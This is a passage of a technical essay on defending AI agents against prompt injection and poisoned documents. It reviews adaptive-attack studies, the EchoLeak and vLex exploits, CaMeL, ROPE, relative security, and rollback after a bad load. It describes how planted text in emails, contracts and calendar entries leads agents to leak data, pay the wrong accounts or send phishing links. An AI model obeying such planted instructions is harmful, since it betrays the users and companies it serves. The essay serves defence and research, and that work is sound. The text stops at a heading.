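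| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request, to see whether the document causes the same action | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

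Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. In a smaller comparison on selected scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required, so a classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag many legitimate business documents. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks using little compute.

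The tests gave attackers advantages that a supplier wouldn't have. The automated search against the classifiers had access to each one's confidence score, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. But a supplier could get some of the same advantages by downloading a public classifier and practising on it in private. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of products like their employers' own.

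Later tests found the same pattern with less extreme numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used attackers who saw only the outcome of each attempt. On one small model, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attack was fixed and 41.8% when it could adapt. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. The paper suggests that lasting defences rely on something an attacker can't easily change, such as a record of where a text came from.

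### What the developers' own tests show

The newest models do much better than these results suggest. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also quotes the card's figures for other models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

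Anthropic published these numbers about its own product and its rivals', but according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it developed the test with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government involvement makes the comparison more credible than a purely internal one. The test has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It is therefore a demanding test of known attacks, but it seems closer to a fixed list than to the unlimited search that Nasr and colleagues ran.

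The number of attempts has a large effect on results like these, as earlier Claude models show:

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200; 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, coding with an adaptive attacker | 7.03%; 2.09% with extra safeguards | Not listed |

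The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on the two system cards. Opus 4.8 appears to do worse on coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because the attacks or settings were different, so a company can't track progress by comparing one card with the next. It should also look for the setting closest to its own use, though none of these settings is a contract archive.

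The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios testing agents that operate a web browser. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had given professional testers 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. This is an excellent result for Opus 5, but if the scenarios were a random sample, it would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Its significance also depends on whether the testers wrote new attacks for Opus 5 or reused older ones.

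If the 0.2% rate applied to the company's 20 malicious contracts, Opus 5 would have about a 4% chance of following at least one of them, even with no classifier. So the choice of model may well matter more than the choice of filter. But multiplying the failure rates of the classifier and the model would understate the combined risk, because the model is also more likely to follow an instruction that looks routine enough to pass the classifier. A contract that stays in the archive can also reach the model hundreds of times, and the model could follow the planted instruction on any of them.

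Neither the Opus 5 benchmark nor *The Attacker Moves Second* tests a model this recent against an attacker who can practise without limit. The system card is probably the better guide to the risk from a supplier who tries one or two sentences. The company should assume that somebody with months to prepare and access to the same model will find some wording that works.

Microsoft uses classifiers and spotlighting but doesn't rely on them to block every injection, and it designs its products so that a successful one should not harm the customer. Some experimental evidence supports checking the model's output as well as its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups that held secrets against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks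 when ordinary code checked each response before the user received it. Such code works well when its programmers know exactly which secret to look for, but it can't tell whether the model approved a supplier's invoice because an employee asked it to or because of an instruction in a document it read.

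## Can a system be built so that untrusted text cannot direct its actions?

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and chat history. If an employee asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve an outsider's email and place it in the model's context alongside private documents. The model would then follow the email's instructions, pick out sensitive information and include it in a request that left the company, without the employee clicking on anything.

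Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account of EchoLeak in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and the researchers published in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

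The email got past several defences, which Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* lists as including Microsoft's injection classifier and the software that removes outside links from Copilot's answers. The classifier missed the email because the instructions in it appeared to address the human recipient. Copilot's answer contained an image, and the data leaked when the employee's browser automatically tried to load it. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that passed the request on.

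Willison (2025) blames a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Copilot would be of little use without the first two. The third is easier to remove, but EchoLeak shows that designers can easily overlook a channel, because few people think of displaying an image as a way to send data.

Vincent, a legal research assistant from vLex, had a different outgoing channel, the user's browser. In PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, security researchers uploaded a document containing an invented witness quotation in white text, with web-page code inside the quotation. When they asked Vincent to list the document's quotations, it repeated the invented one, and the browser ran the code as part of Vincent's own page. The code displayed a fake login screen that would have sent any password typed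 into it to the attacker. Other code could have run each time a user reopened the saved conversation.

This too was a demonstration, which Mondaq, a site for legal articles, dates to December 2025. PromptArmor reported no compromise of vLex's servers and no leak between customers, and vLex fixed the problem before publication. Mondaq advises law firms to check documents as they enter the system rather than answers as they leave it. That advice is incomplete for Vincent, because displaying every answer as plain text would have prevented the fake login screen from appearing, whatever the document contained. That fix is as dependable as a parameterised query because in both cases the software treats untrusted text only as data.

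### Fixing the plan before reading

An ordinary agent chooses its next step after reading each new text, so one bad text can influence every step that follows. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that plan before they read anything untrusted. A planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, which the system then carries out.

Suppose an employee asks for an email summarising O'Neill Haulage's contract. The plan is to fetch the contract, summarise it and send the summary to the employee. An instruction on page 13 to approve O'Neill's invoices has no effect on this plan, which contains no approval step.

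An ordinary program must run the plan and block any other action. If the model has the plan in its context but can still call any tool, it can abandon the plan as soon as it reads page 13. Even a strictly enforced plan fixes the steps but not the information they use. Text in O'Neill's contract can still make the summary false. If the employee asks the system to send the summary to "the contact named in the contract", O'Neill also chooses who receives it.

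### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that a privileged model plans and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the text and returns values but can't call tools. The privileged model can refer to a value by a name such as `rate` without seeing the value itself.

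If O'Neill's contract contains an instruction, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools. Dongol says an injection in this design can only corrupt an answer. A corrupted answer can still do a lot of damage, for example if the question was which bank account to pay.

Hiding untrusted content from a planner can also cause it to make mistakes. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested PFI, a system that hides content this way. In one test, the user asked PFI to send some keys from a code-hosting account to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. The planner received only a placeholder for the address, so it invented an address and sent the keys there.

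### Following each value to its source

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the basic design. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. For O'Neill's rate, the program might look like this:

```
contract = fetch_contract("O'Neill Haulage")
rate = ask_reader(contract, "rate per mile", type="number")
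send_email("buyer@company.example", rate)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program line by line. The quarantined model answers the question in the second line, and the interpreter tags the answer with its source and who may see it. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow a rate from a contract to appear in an email to an employee, but prohibit a contract from supplying the recipient's address.

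A tag protects a value only while the software keeps the two together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers one agent delegating work to another. If the first agent writes its request in ordinary language, it can include text copied from a contract, which the second agent then receives as part of its instructions. The paper's extension passes such values separately, with their tags still attached.

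Tracking tags in this way is a form of information flow control, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues use two labels in their examples, "untrusted" and "secret". A value can have either, both or neither, and the rule for combining them is simple:

`labels of a result = all the labels of everything that went into it`

| Value | Labels | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
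| The employee's request | None | May direct any action |
| The rate in O'Neill's contract | Untrusted | May appear in an answer, but not decide who gets paid |
| The company's haulage budget | Secret | May not leave the company |
| Whether O'Neill's rate is within budget | Untrusted, secret | Neither decides a payment nor leaves the company |

Garby and colleagues also label the conversation itself. Once a model has read O'Neill's contract, everything it later writes in that conversation counts as untrusted, because nobody can tell which words the contract influenced.

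Labels only accumulate under this rule, so a long-running system would eventually label nearly everything untrusted and secret unless it could remove labels. Garby and colleagues provide an explicit command that marks a value as trusted without making it any less secret. If somebody phones O'Neill to confirm a bank account, the program can then mark the account as trusted. An auditor can find every place where the program uses the command.

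The tracking is hard to get right. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, suppose a program sets a note to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the note secret, but anyone who reads "yes" learns that the balance is high. The second leak is in the loop that retries a failed program, which CaMeL doesn't track. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough retries can leak the whole secret.

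Neither leak is easy for a supplier to exploit, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading any contracts, but both undermine the claim that the design guarantees secrecy. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward, and proved its security properties with software that checks each step of a proof. They proved that secret inputs can't affect public outputs, though the proof doesn't cover whether a program finishes.

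### Reading 10,000 contracts separately

The company can apply the dual-model design to its whole collection by giving each contract to a fresh copy of a reading model that has no tools and no access to any other contract. The conversation ends once the model has processed that contract. Garby and colleagues use the same idea to extract postcodes from addresses. They give the model its instructions once, then open a temporary branch of the conversation for each address and discard it afterwards, so no address can affect how the model handles the next.

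The reading model returns a few fields, each with a fixed type, and ordinary code rejects anything else:

| Field | Values the code accepts | What a malicious contract could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per mile | $0.50 to $10 | Make its supplier look cheapest |
| End date | A date from 2020 to 2040 | Hide that it is about to expire |
| Termination clause | Yes, no or unclear | Keep itself off a list |
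| Contract it replaces | An earlier contract with the same supplier | Cancel its supplier's own earlier terms |

The fields do not include the supplier's name because the company already knows which account uploaded the file, so code can attach the name. If the code accepted any contract number in the last field, O'Neill could make a rival's contract appear to have been replaced. With the restriction on accepted values, a malicious contract can falsify its own fields and its supplier's earlier terms, but not another supplier's record.

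Ordinary code then sorts, counts and adds up the fields, so no model reads two contracts together. This puts a calculable limit on the damage malicious contracts can do. Suppose the fields show 312 contracts with no termination clause, and 20 of the 10,000 contracts are malicious. If the model made no other reading errors, the true number is between 292 and 332. The same 20 contracts could change the average rate by less than two cents. But one false rate is enough to put a supplier at the top of a list of the cheapest, so somebody should check that supplier's contract before the company acts on it.

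A fixed type limits what a field can contain, but the field's value can still trigger an action. If the reading model fills in a field called "approve invoice" and a program pays whenever the answer is yes, O'Neill only has to get the model to answer yes. Fields should therefore describe the contract and leave the decision to rules the company wrote in advance.

This method doesn't fit questions that need a description in words, such as "Which contracts have unusual liability terms?" Any model that later compares the descriptions will read text that suppliers have influenced, so it should have no tools either. A quotation that the company stores as evidence is also free text, so it should go to a person as plain text and never to an agent that can send email. An agreement and its amendments also have to go to the same reader, so one bad amendment can corrupt the result for that supplier.

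The reading costs no more than the contract-by-contract search described earlier, about $600 at Astra's list price. This is probably the best design available for a company that mostly wants facts from a large archive. It doesn't depend on detecting an attack, and unlike voting across passages, it doesn't need several documents to agree.

### How much work do protected agents complete?

An agent that handles varied requests is harder to protect than a program that fills in fields. Researchers usually test such agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, an office with email and a calendar, and a travel service. Each attack pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and places an instruction in something the agent will read. A commonly used set has 629 such pairs. In one case, the user asks about appointments on a certain day, and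 a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward a security code from the user's email. Researchers record how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

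Later tests by other teams confirm CaMeL's security but not its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack and 195 of 629 with one. SecureClaw completed 59 and 356, but a few attacks against it succeeded. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

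Researchers with a rival system have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to fit its test. But a planner that has to write a whole program before seeing any data will fail whenever the data differs from what the program assumes. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to revise their plans.

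### Attackers who know the design

Many classifiers looked strong against a fixed list of attacks until researchers adapted the attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same could happen to designs like CaMeL, which researchers have also tested mostly on fixed lists. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, the authoriser from the compaction tests. Progent uses a program to check every tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading tool outputs. Narisetty's team presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

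| Averages over three settings | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but it was a weak test because the researchers wrote only one attack by hand and did not optimise it. They note that its gentler wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every attack in the office setting even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this kind.

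Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, *AutoDojo* (2026), a program that several of them had helped write. It repeatedly rewrites each injection based on how the defended agent responds. On AgentDyn, its attacks on Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the three models tested. DRIFT, which uses a model to judge whether an action fits the user's intent, did worse. With one agent model, optimisation raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. In both systems, a model that can read the attacker's text helps decide what the agent may do, so better wording can still help the attacker.

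### Checking where each value came from

Ma and colleagues propose ROPE, a defence that uses no model in its final check. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent read everything and change its plan, but it controls the sensitive details of each action, such as who receives a payment or an email.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and decides where each sensitive detail may come from. Permitted sources include the request, a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, and the user's protected records. While the agent works, ordinary software records the source of everything it reads. When the agent tries to send money, a program looks for the exact recipient in the permitted sources and blocks the payment if the recipient isn't there.

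Suppose an employee writes, "Pay O'Neill's March invoice to the account in our supplier records." The agent may read the invoice, the contract and any related emails. If the invoice contains a different account number, a payment to that account will fail however the attacker words the invoice, because the number isn't in the supplier records. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write is never used for a detail protected this way. The proof assumes that the platform identifies sources correctly, that the agent's own actions can't put untrusted values into the protected records, and that the list of sensitive details is complete.

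On AgentDyn, ROPE allowed 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks across four models. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, an agent using ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, 18.3% for one using DRIFT and 6.7% for one using Progent. Optimising the attacks with *AutoDojo* made almost no difference to how many succeeded. These are the developers' own results with models from 2024 and 2025, so the completion rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve, but ROPE's advantage over the other defences is large enough to take seriously.

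Fifty-one attacks succeeded against ROPE across all the models and both benchmarks. In 23 of them, the agent's answer recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. ROPE checks only tool calls, so it could not block the answer. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In one of these, a user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. The recipient was correct, and no rule about sources can determine what the body of a message should contain. A company can limit this by sending only typed fields, or by removing links from messages that draw on outside text, but some false or harmful sentences will get through.

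### When the document has to supply the answer

The other seven attacks succeeded because the user had left a sensitive detail entirely to a document, as in the earlier example of paying whatever a notice says. In one test without an attack, ROPE blocked the payment of a genuine electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. It could not distinguish the real account number from one an attacker had put in the same place. ROPE had blocked something in 96 of the tasks that failed without an attack, and 83 of those were of this kind.

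In some requests, the plan itself comes from the document, as in "do what John's email asks". Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem in this area. A system that fixes its plan before reading can't carry out such a request. ROPE can carry out some of them if the platform has authenticated John's email and the user named him as a source, but then John decides what happens. That may be fine for a trusted colleague. It may not be for a supplier, and no design can follow the supplier's instructions while also preventing the supplier from directing the agent.

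The company can avoid many of these cases by keeping sensitive details in its own records. For example, it can store each supplier's bank account there after somebody has confirmed it by phone. The agent can then take the amount from the invoice and the account from the records, and a program can compare the amount with the purchase order.

### Who writes the rules?

Each of these systems needs someone to write a policy that defines which data is sensitive and what may be done with it. Writing one takes effort, and researchers often avoid it too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* used a trivial policy in its evaluations, although its design supports stricter ones. Without a useful policy, CaMeL still prevents a document from adding steps to the plan, but the document can determine the values those steps use.

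Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft a list of the sensitive details and default rules for each setting, which they then reviewed. They used the same model to adapt the rules to each request. When they tried cheaper models for this step, attacks succeeded up to 5.8% of the time because the models loosened too many rules. Allowing these models only to tighten the defaults reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of the tasks, half as many as with Opus.

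The burden is smaller for a company whose agent has a narrow purpose. An agent for contracts may have thirty tools, but most of them only read, and perhaps three can send messages, make payments or change supplier records. A few people can write and test rules for three tools. An assistant that has to handle anything an employee might ask needs far more rules, and the most serious mistake is to leave something out. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, another label-tracking system, treats a value with a forgotten label as trusted. New sources should start out untrusted, so that a forgotten label blocks legitimate work, which somebody will notice.

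Pasted text is a problem here, as it was for the authoriser. If an employee pastes a supplier's words into a request, the system treats those words as trusted unless the program they were copied from passes along their source.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys documents

Benchmarks can't show that a system will resist every attack, so Dongol looks for a property that can be proved. The traditional one, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the user's secrets. That is too strict for a useful agent. If Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her free times, it has to reveal some information from her calendar to outsiders.

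Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same controls, but its model never obeys an instruction in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends. The real agent is relatively secure if:

`every leak of the real agent is also a leak of the reference agent`

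If an assistant obeys an instruction in an email to send Alice's calendar, it passes the test, because the attacker could have learned the same information by asking for a meeting. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no meeting request would have revealed the code. The assistant's normal task sets the limit on what it may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate disclosure policy.

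Dongol acknowledges a weakness in the definition. If a supplier can submit one guess at the company's haulage budget, and the agent replies only "right" or "wrong", then for any two possible budgets, some guess would tell them apart. An injection that reveals the exact budget therefore adds no new leak under the definition, even though the supplier learns far more than from one guess. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case. The framework covers only leaks, so it doesn't consider an injection that makes the agent delete a file. It also excludes agents that choose every step as they go.

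In the defense that Dongol calls a fence, the system removes every tool that an injection could use before the agent reads any untrusted text, and never restores them. Dongol's main practical result is a proof that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for any plan and any wording of the attack. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call, that the point at which the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

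The system must restrict an agent's tools before the agent reads untrusted text. If the agent loses its email tool only after reading a contract, an injection in the contract can make the agent use the tool in between. An agent that works through many contracts can have its tools back only in a fresh session, because the old context still contains the previous contract. A system that blocks everything is perfectly secure by this definition, so a company must measure completed tasks separately.

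Dongol's proofs also assume that displaying an answer has no effect an outsider can see, and the paper gives loading an image as an example of what would break this assumption. EchoLeak broke it by loading an image. Restricting Copilot's email tool would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through the user's browser.

### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, most of these systems ask the user, and their security then depends heavily on what exactly the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the system lets the agent use its email tool once. The agent follows an injected instruction first and uses that permission to send her private data, so her own reply never goes out. If she instead approves the exact message and recipient, the system blocks the injected email because it doesn't match. This solves the problem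 except for a small leak through timing.

Approving exact details takes more attention, which worsens the fatigue described earlier, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can aim their text at the person approving. Checking sources can reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a month, 390 of them to accounts already in its supplier records. If the amounts match the purchase orders, a program can approve those 390 payments. A person then has ten new accounts to confirm, and has time to phone each supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

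## Can the effects of a bad load be undone?

Some false contracts will get past every check and approval described so far, and the company will find out only after the system has used them. Deleting the files then won't fully undo the load, because the system will already have copied and reworked their contents in several other places.

| Place | What a bad contract may leave there | How to reverse it |
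|---|---|---|
| File store | The original and its extracted text | Delete both |
| Index | About 14 passages and their embeddings | Delete them by file number, or restore an earlier copy of the index |
| Summaries and saved answers | Statements that rely on the contract | Delete them and generate new ones |
| Agent memory | Notes and reusable procedures | Delete the affected notes, or restore an earlier memory |
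| Model weights | Small changes to many of the model's numbers | Return to earlier weights, retrain, or try to make the model forget |
| Outside world | Emails, payments and whatever people did because of them | Take a further action that makes up for the first |

A bad load is harder to undo towards the bottom of the table, partly because the link to the original file gets weaker. A passage in the index is usually stored with its file number. A summary of ten contracts is new text, and you can't tell from its wording which contract a wrong figure came from. Model weights contain no record of the sources used to train them.

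### A bad batch, from 09:00 to 15:00

Suppose that at 09:00 the company adds 500 contracts from a scanning firm to its archive of 10,000, and some of them state the wrong haulage rates. By 15:00, employees have added 120 valid contracts, and the agent has sent 40 emails and paid three invoices that it checked against the rates in the archive. A buyer then notices that a rate in one of the emails differs from the signed copy on her desk. The company can't yet tell whether the firm made a mistake or somebody tampered with the files, or how many of the 500 are wrong.

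The company should first stop the system from using the batch. The quickest way is to exclude the batch's number from every search, which takes effect at once and preserves the files as evidence. The company should also suspend the agent's email and payment tools, close any open session that may already have the bad text in its context, and pause training jobs and any program that automatically deletes old backups. Employees can keep asking about the other contracts in the meantime.

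Next the company has to find everything that came from the batch. Suppose a log shows that the model had passages from the batch in its context when it wrote nine of the emails, approved two of the payments, and saved a memory note at 10:00. Two later emails relied on that note without retrieving any contract, so 11 emails are suspect. The company has to trace each suspect item to whatever used it, and repeat this until it finds nothing new. This applies the labelling rule from information flow control after the event.

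The model may not have used the text, so some of the 11 emails may be correct. But without the log, the company would have to check all 40 emails, all three payments and every note saved since 09:00.

The company can repair the index by deleting the batch's 7,000 passages or by restoring the snapshot (a saved copy of the whole index) that it took at 08:55. Deletion is quicker and keeps the 120 valid contracts, but it removes only what the batch added. If a bad contract led the system to mark O'Neill Haulage's genuine contract as replaced, deleting the bad one leaves that mark in place, but the snapshot still has the old entry. Restoring is therefore safer when a load can change existing records or when the company doesn't fully trust its provenance records.

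Unlike Cloudflare's feature file, an archive accumulates documents, so restoring the snapshot also removes the day's valid work. The company has to reload the 120 contracts from the original files, in the order they arrived, so that amendments apply correctly. It shouldn't copy their entries from the faulty index, because the batch may have affected those too. It also has to repeat deletions. If it removed a document at noon at a supplier's request, restoring the 08:55 snapshot will bring it back.

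Either method should leave 10,120 contracts and 141,680 passages. The totals can match even if the contents are wrong, so the company should also repeat the questions that led to the suspect emails, run the 300 test questions it keeps for new batches, and search for phrases that occur only in the bad contracts. Somebody can then compare the 500 files with signed copies and reload the correct ones.

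The emails and payments remain. One payment is still waiting at the bank, so the company can cancel it. The other has reached the supplier, so the company asks for a credit against the next invoice. This is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. The company can't unsend the 11 emails, but it can send corrections for the wrong ones. Each correction should state both the false rate and the right one, so that readers can tell whether they relied on the false rate. A correction may still come too late for a buyer who has already turned down a cheaper haulier.

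### Tracing planted text from a wrong answer

The buyer in this example could identify the batch quickly, but often the company will have only a wrong answer and an archive of 140,000 passages to work from.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It repeats the search for that question and asks a language model whether each retrieved passage leads towards the reported answer. It removes the passages that do and repeats the search until it has found as many harmless passages as the system normally retrieves.

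The researchers tested the method against three attacks on three public collections, using 50 wrong answers in each case. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Accuracy stayed at or above 96.4% even when attackers who knew the method added the correct answer to their texts, or a sentence claiming that the text supported it.

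These tests assume that the user is right. The method prompts the model to judge whether a passage supports the reported answer "regardless of whether it is correct". If an employee remembers O'Neill's old rate and reports the new one as an error, RAGForensics will probably flag the genuine amendment. It also checks for errors that didn't come from the collection by rerunning the question without the flagged passages. That check wouldn't help here, because removing the amendment would change the answer. A person should therefore read the flagged passages before the company deletes them. The method also can't trace an attack meant only to cause random errors, and each report leads only to the passages behind one question.

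A passage of 800 tokens may contain one false sentence among several true ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the false words. The system saves the exact text the model received for each answer. When somebody flags an answer, it hides one part of that text at a time and asks the model again. If hiding a passage makes the wrong answer disappear, the system repeats the test on the sentences in that passage, then on phrases within the sentence it identifies.

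They measure success with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked characters that were planted with the share of planted characters that the system marked. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over six models, the scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Wikipedia passages and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a more varied collection of web pages. These scores aren't comparable with the RAGForensics percentages, which count whole passages. The scores also cover only answers that matched a planted claim. With the web pages, 27% to 48% of the responses from the four open models were answers that matched no planted claim.

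In the contracts example, finding the sentence is most useful as evidence. The company could hide one false clause from searches and keep the rest of the contract, but if a supplier planted that clause deliberately, the other clauses are suspect too. Both methods also depend on somebody noticing the error, and the most harmful false rates look right to everyone who reads them.

### Returning an agent to an earlier state

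An agent's state can also go wrong during a long task. Many agent systems save copies of this state, called checkpoints, so that the agent can go back and try again.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint holds the agent's context and the files in its working folder. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes notes on what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files, and adds the notes.

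In one test of AgentRewind, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately faulty test files. An agent that carried on made new faulty files that didn't match the originals. One that restarted recovered the files but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

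Across 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only continue and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and gave the agent another chance from the same point. It recovered in 8% of them by continuing and in 30% with AgentRewind. Removing parts of the system had a large effect:

| What the agent had after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
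| Restored files, restored context and notes | 87.8% |
| Restored files and notes, but the old context | 65.9% |
| Restored files and context, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Restored context and notes, but the changed files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring neither, presumably because the agent then worked from a description of files that no longer existed. The company faces the same risk if it restores its index to 08:55 but leaves the agent's memory at 15:00.

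AgentRewind deals with the agent's own mistakes, and the tests told the agent which requirement it had failed. A false rate in a contract produces no such message. The notes could also preserve the problem, since an agent that writes down O'Neill's false rate before going back will still have it afterwards. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps general lessons from the failed attempt but drops claims about the current state that the restoration has made untrue. It also marks observations that depended on undone actions for rechecking. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points, but it targets outdated claims rather than planted ones. To stop a planted claim, the company would also have to record the source of each note and drop any that came from the bad batch.

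Checkpoints need to include the agent's memory as well. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes long-term memory in each saved state, so restoring a checkpoint removes any false note written after it. When the system confirms an attack, it restores the latest checkpoint and withdraws the agent's more dangerous tools until the agent has behaved safely for several steps. This removes a false note only if the system detects the attack before saving another checkpoint. If the agent saved the note at 10:00 and the latest checkpoint is from 14:55, restoring that checkpoint also restores the note.

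The full system cut unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% of tasks for one agent design. That result covers clean runs and five kinds of attack. The system also used input filters, action checks and tool restrictions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rollback. An agent with persistent memory still behaved unsafely in about 56% of tasks when attackers inserted a false conversation history. These tests used simulated tools.

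Restoring an earlier state is often not enough even for ordinary errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. In 72%, the agents received evidence against the error before the run failed, but they usually did not act on it. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on the model's judgements, but the study suggests that agents are poor at deciding when to return to an earlier state.

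### Why a restored agent can pay twice

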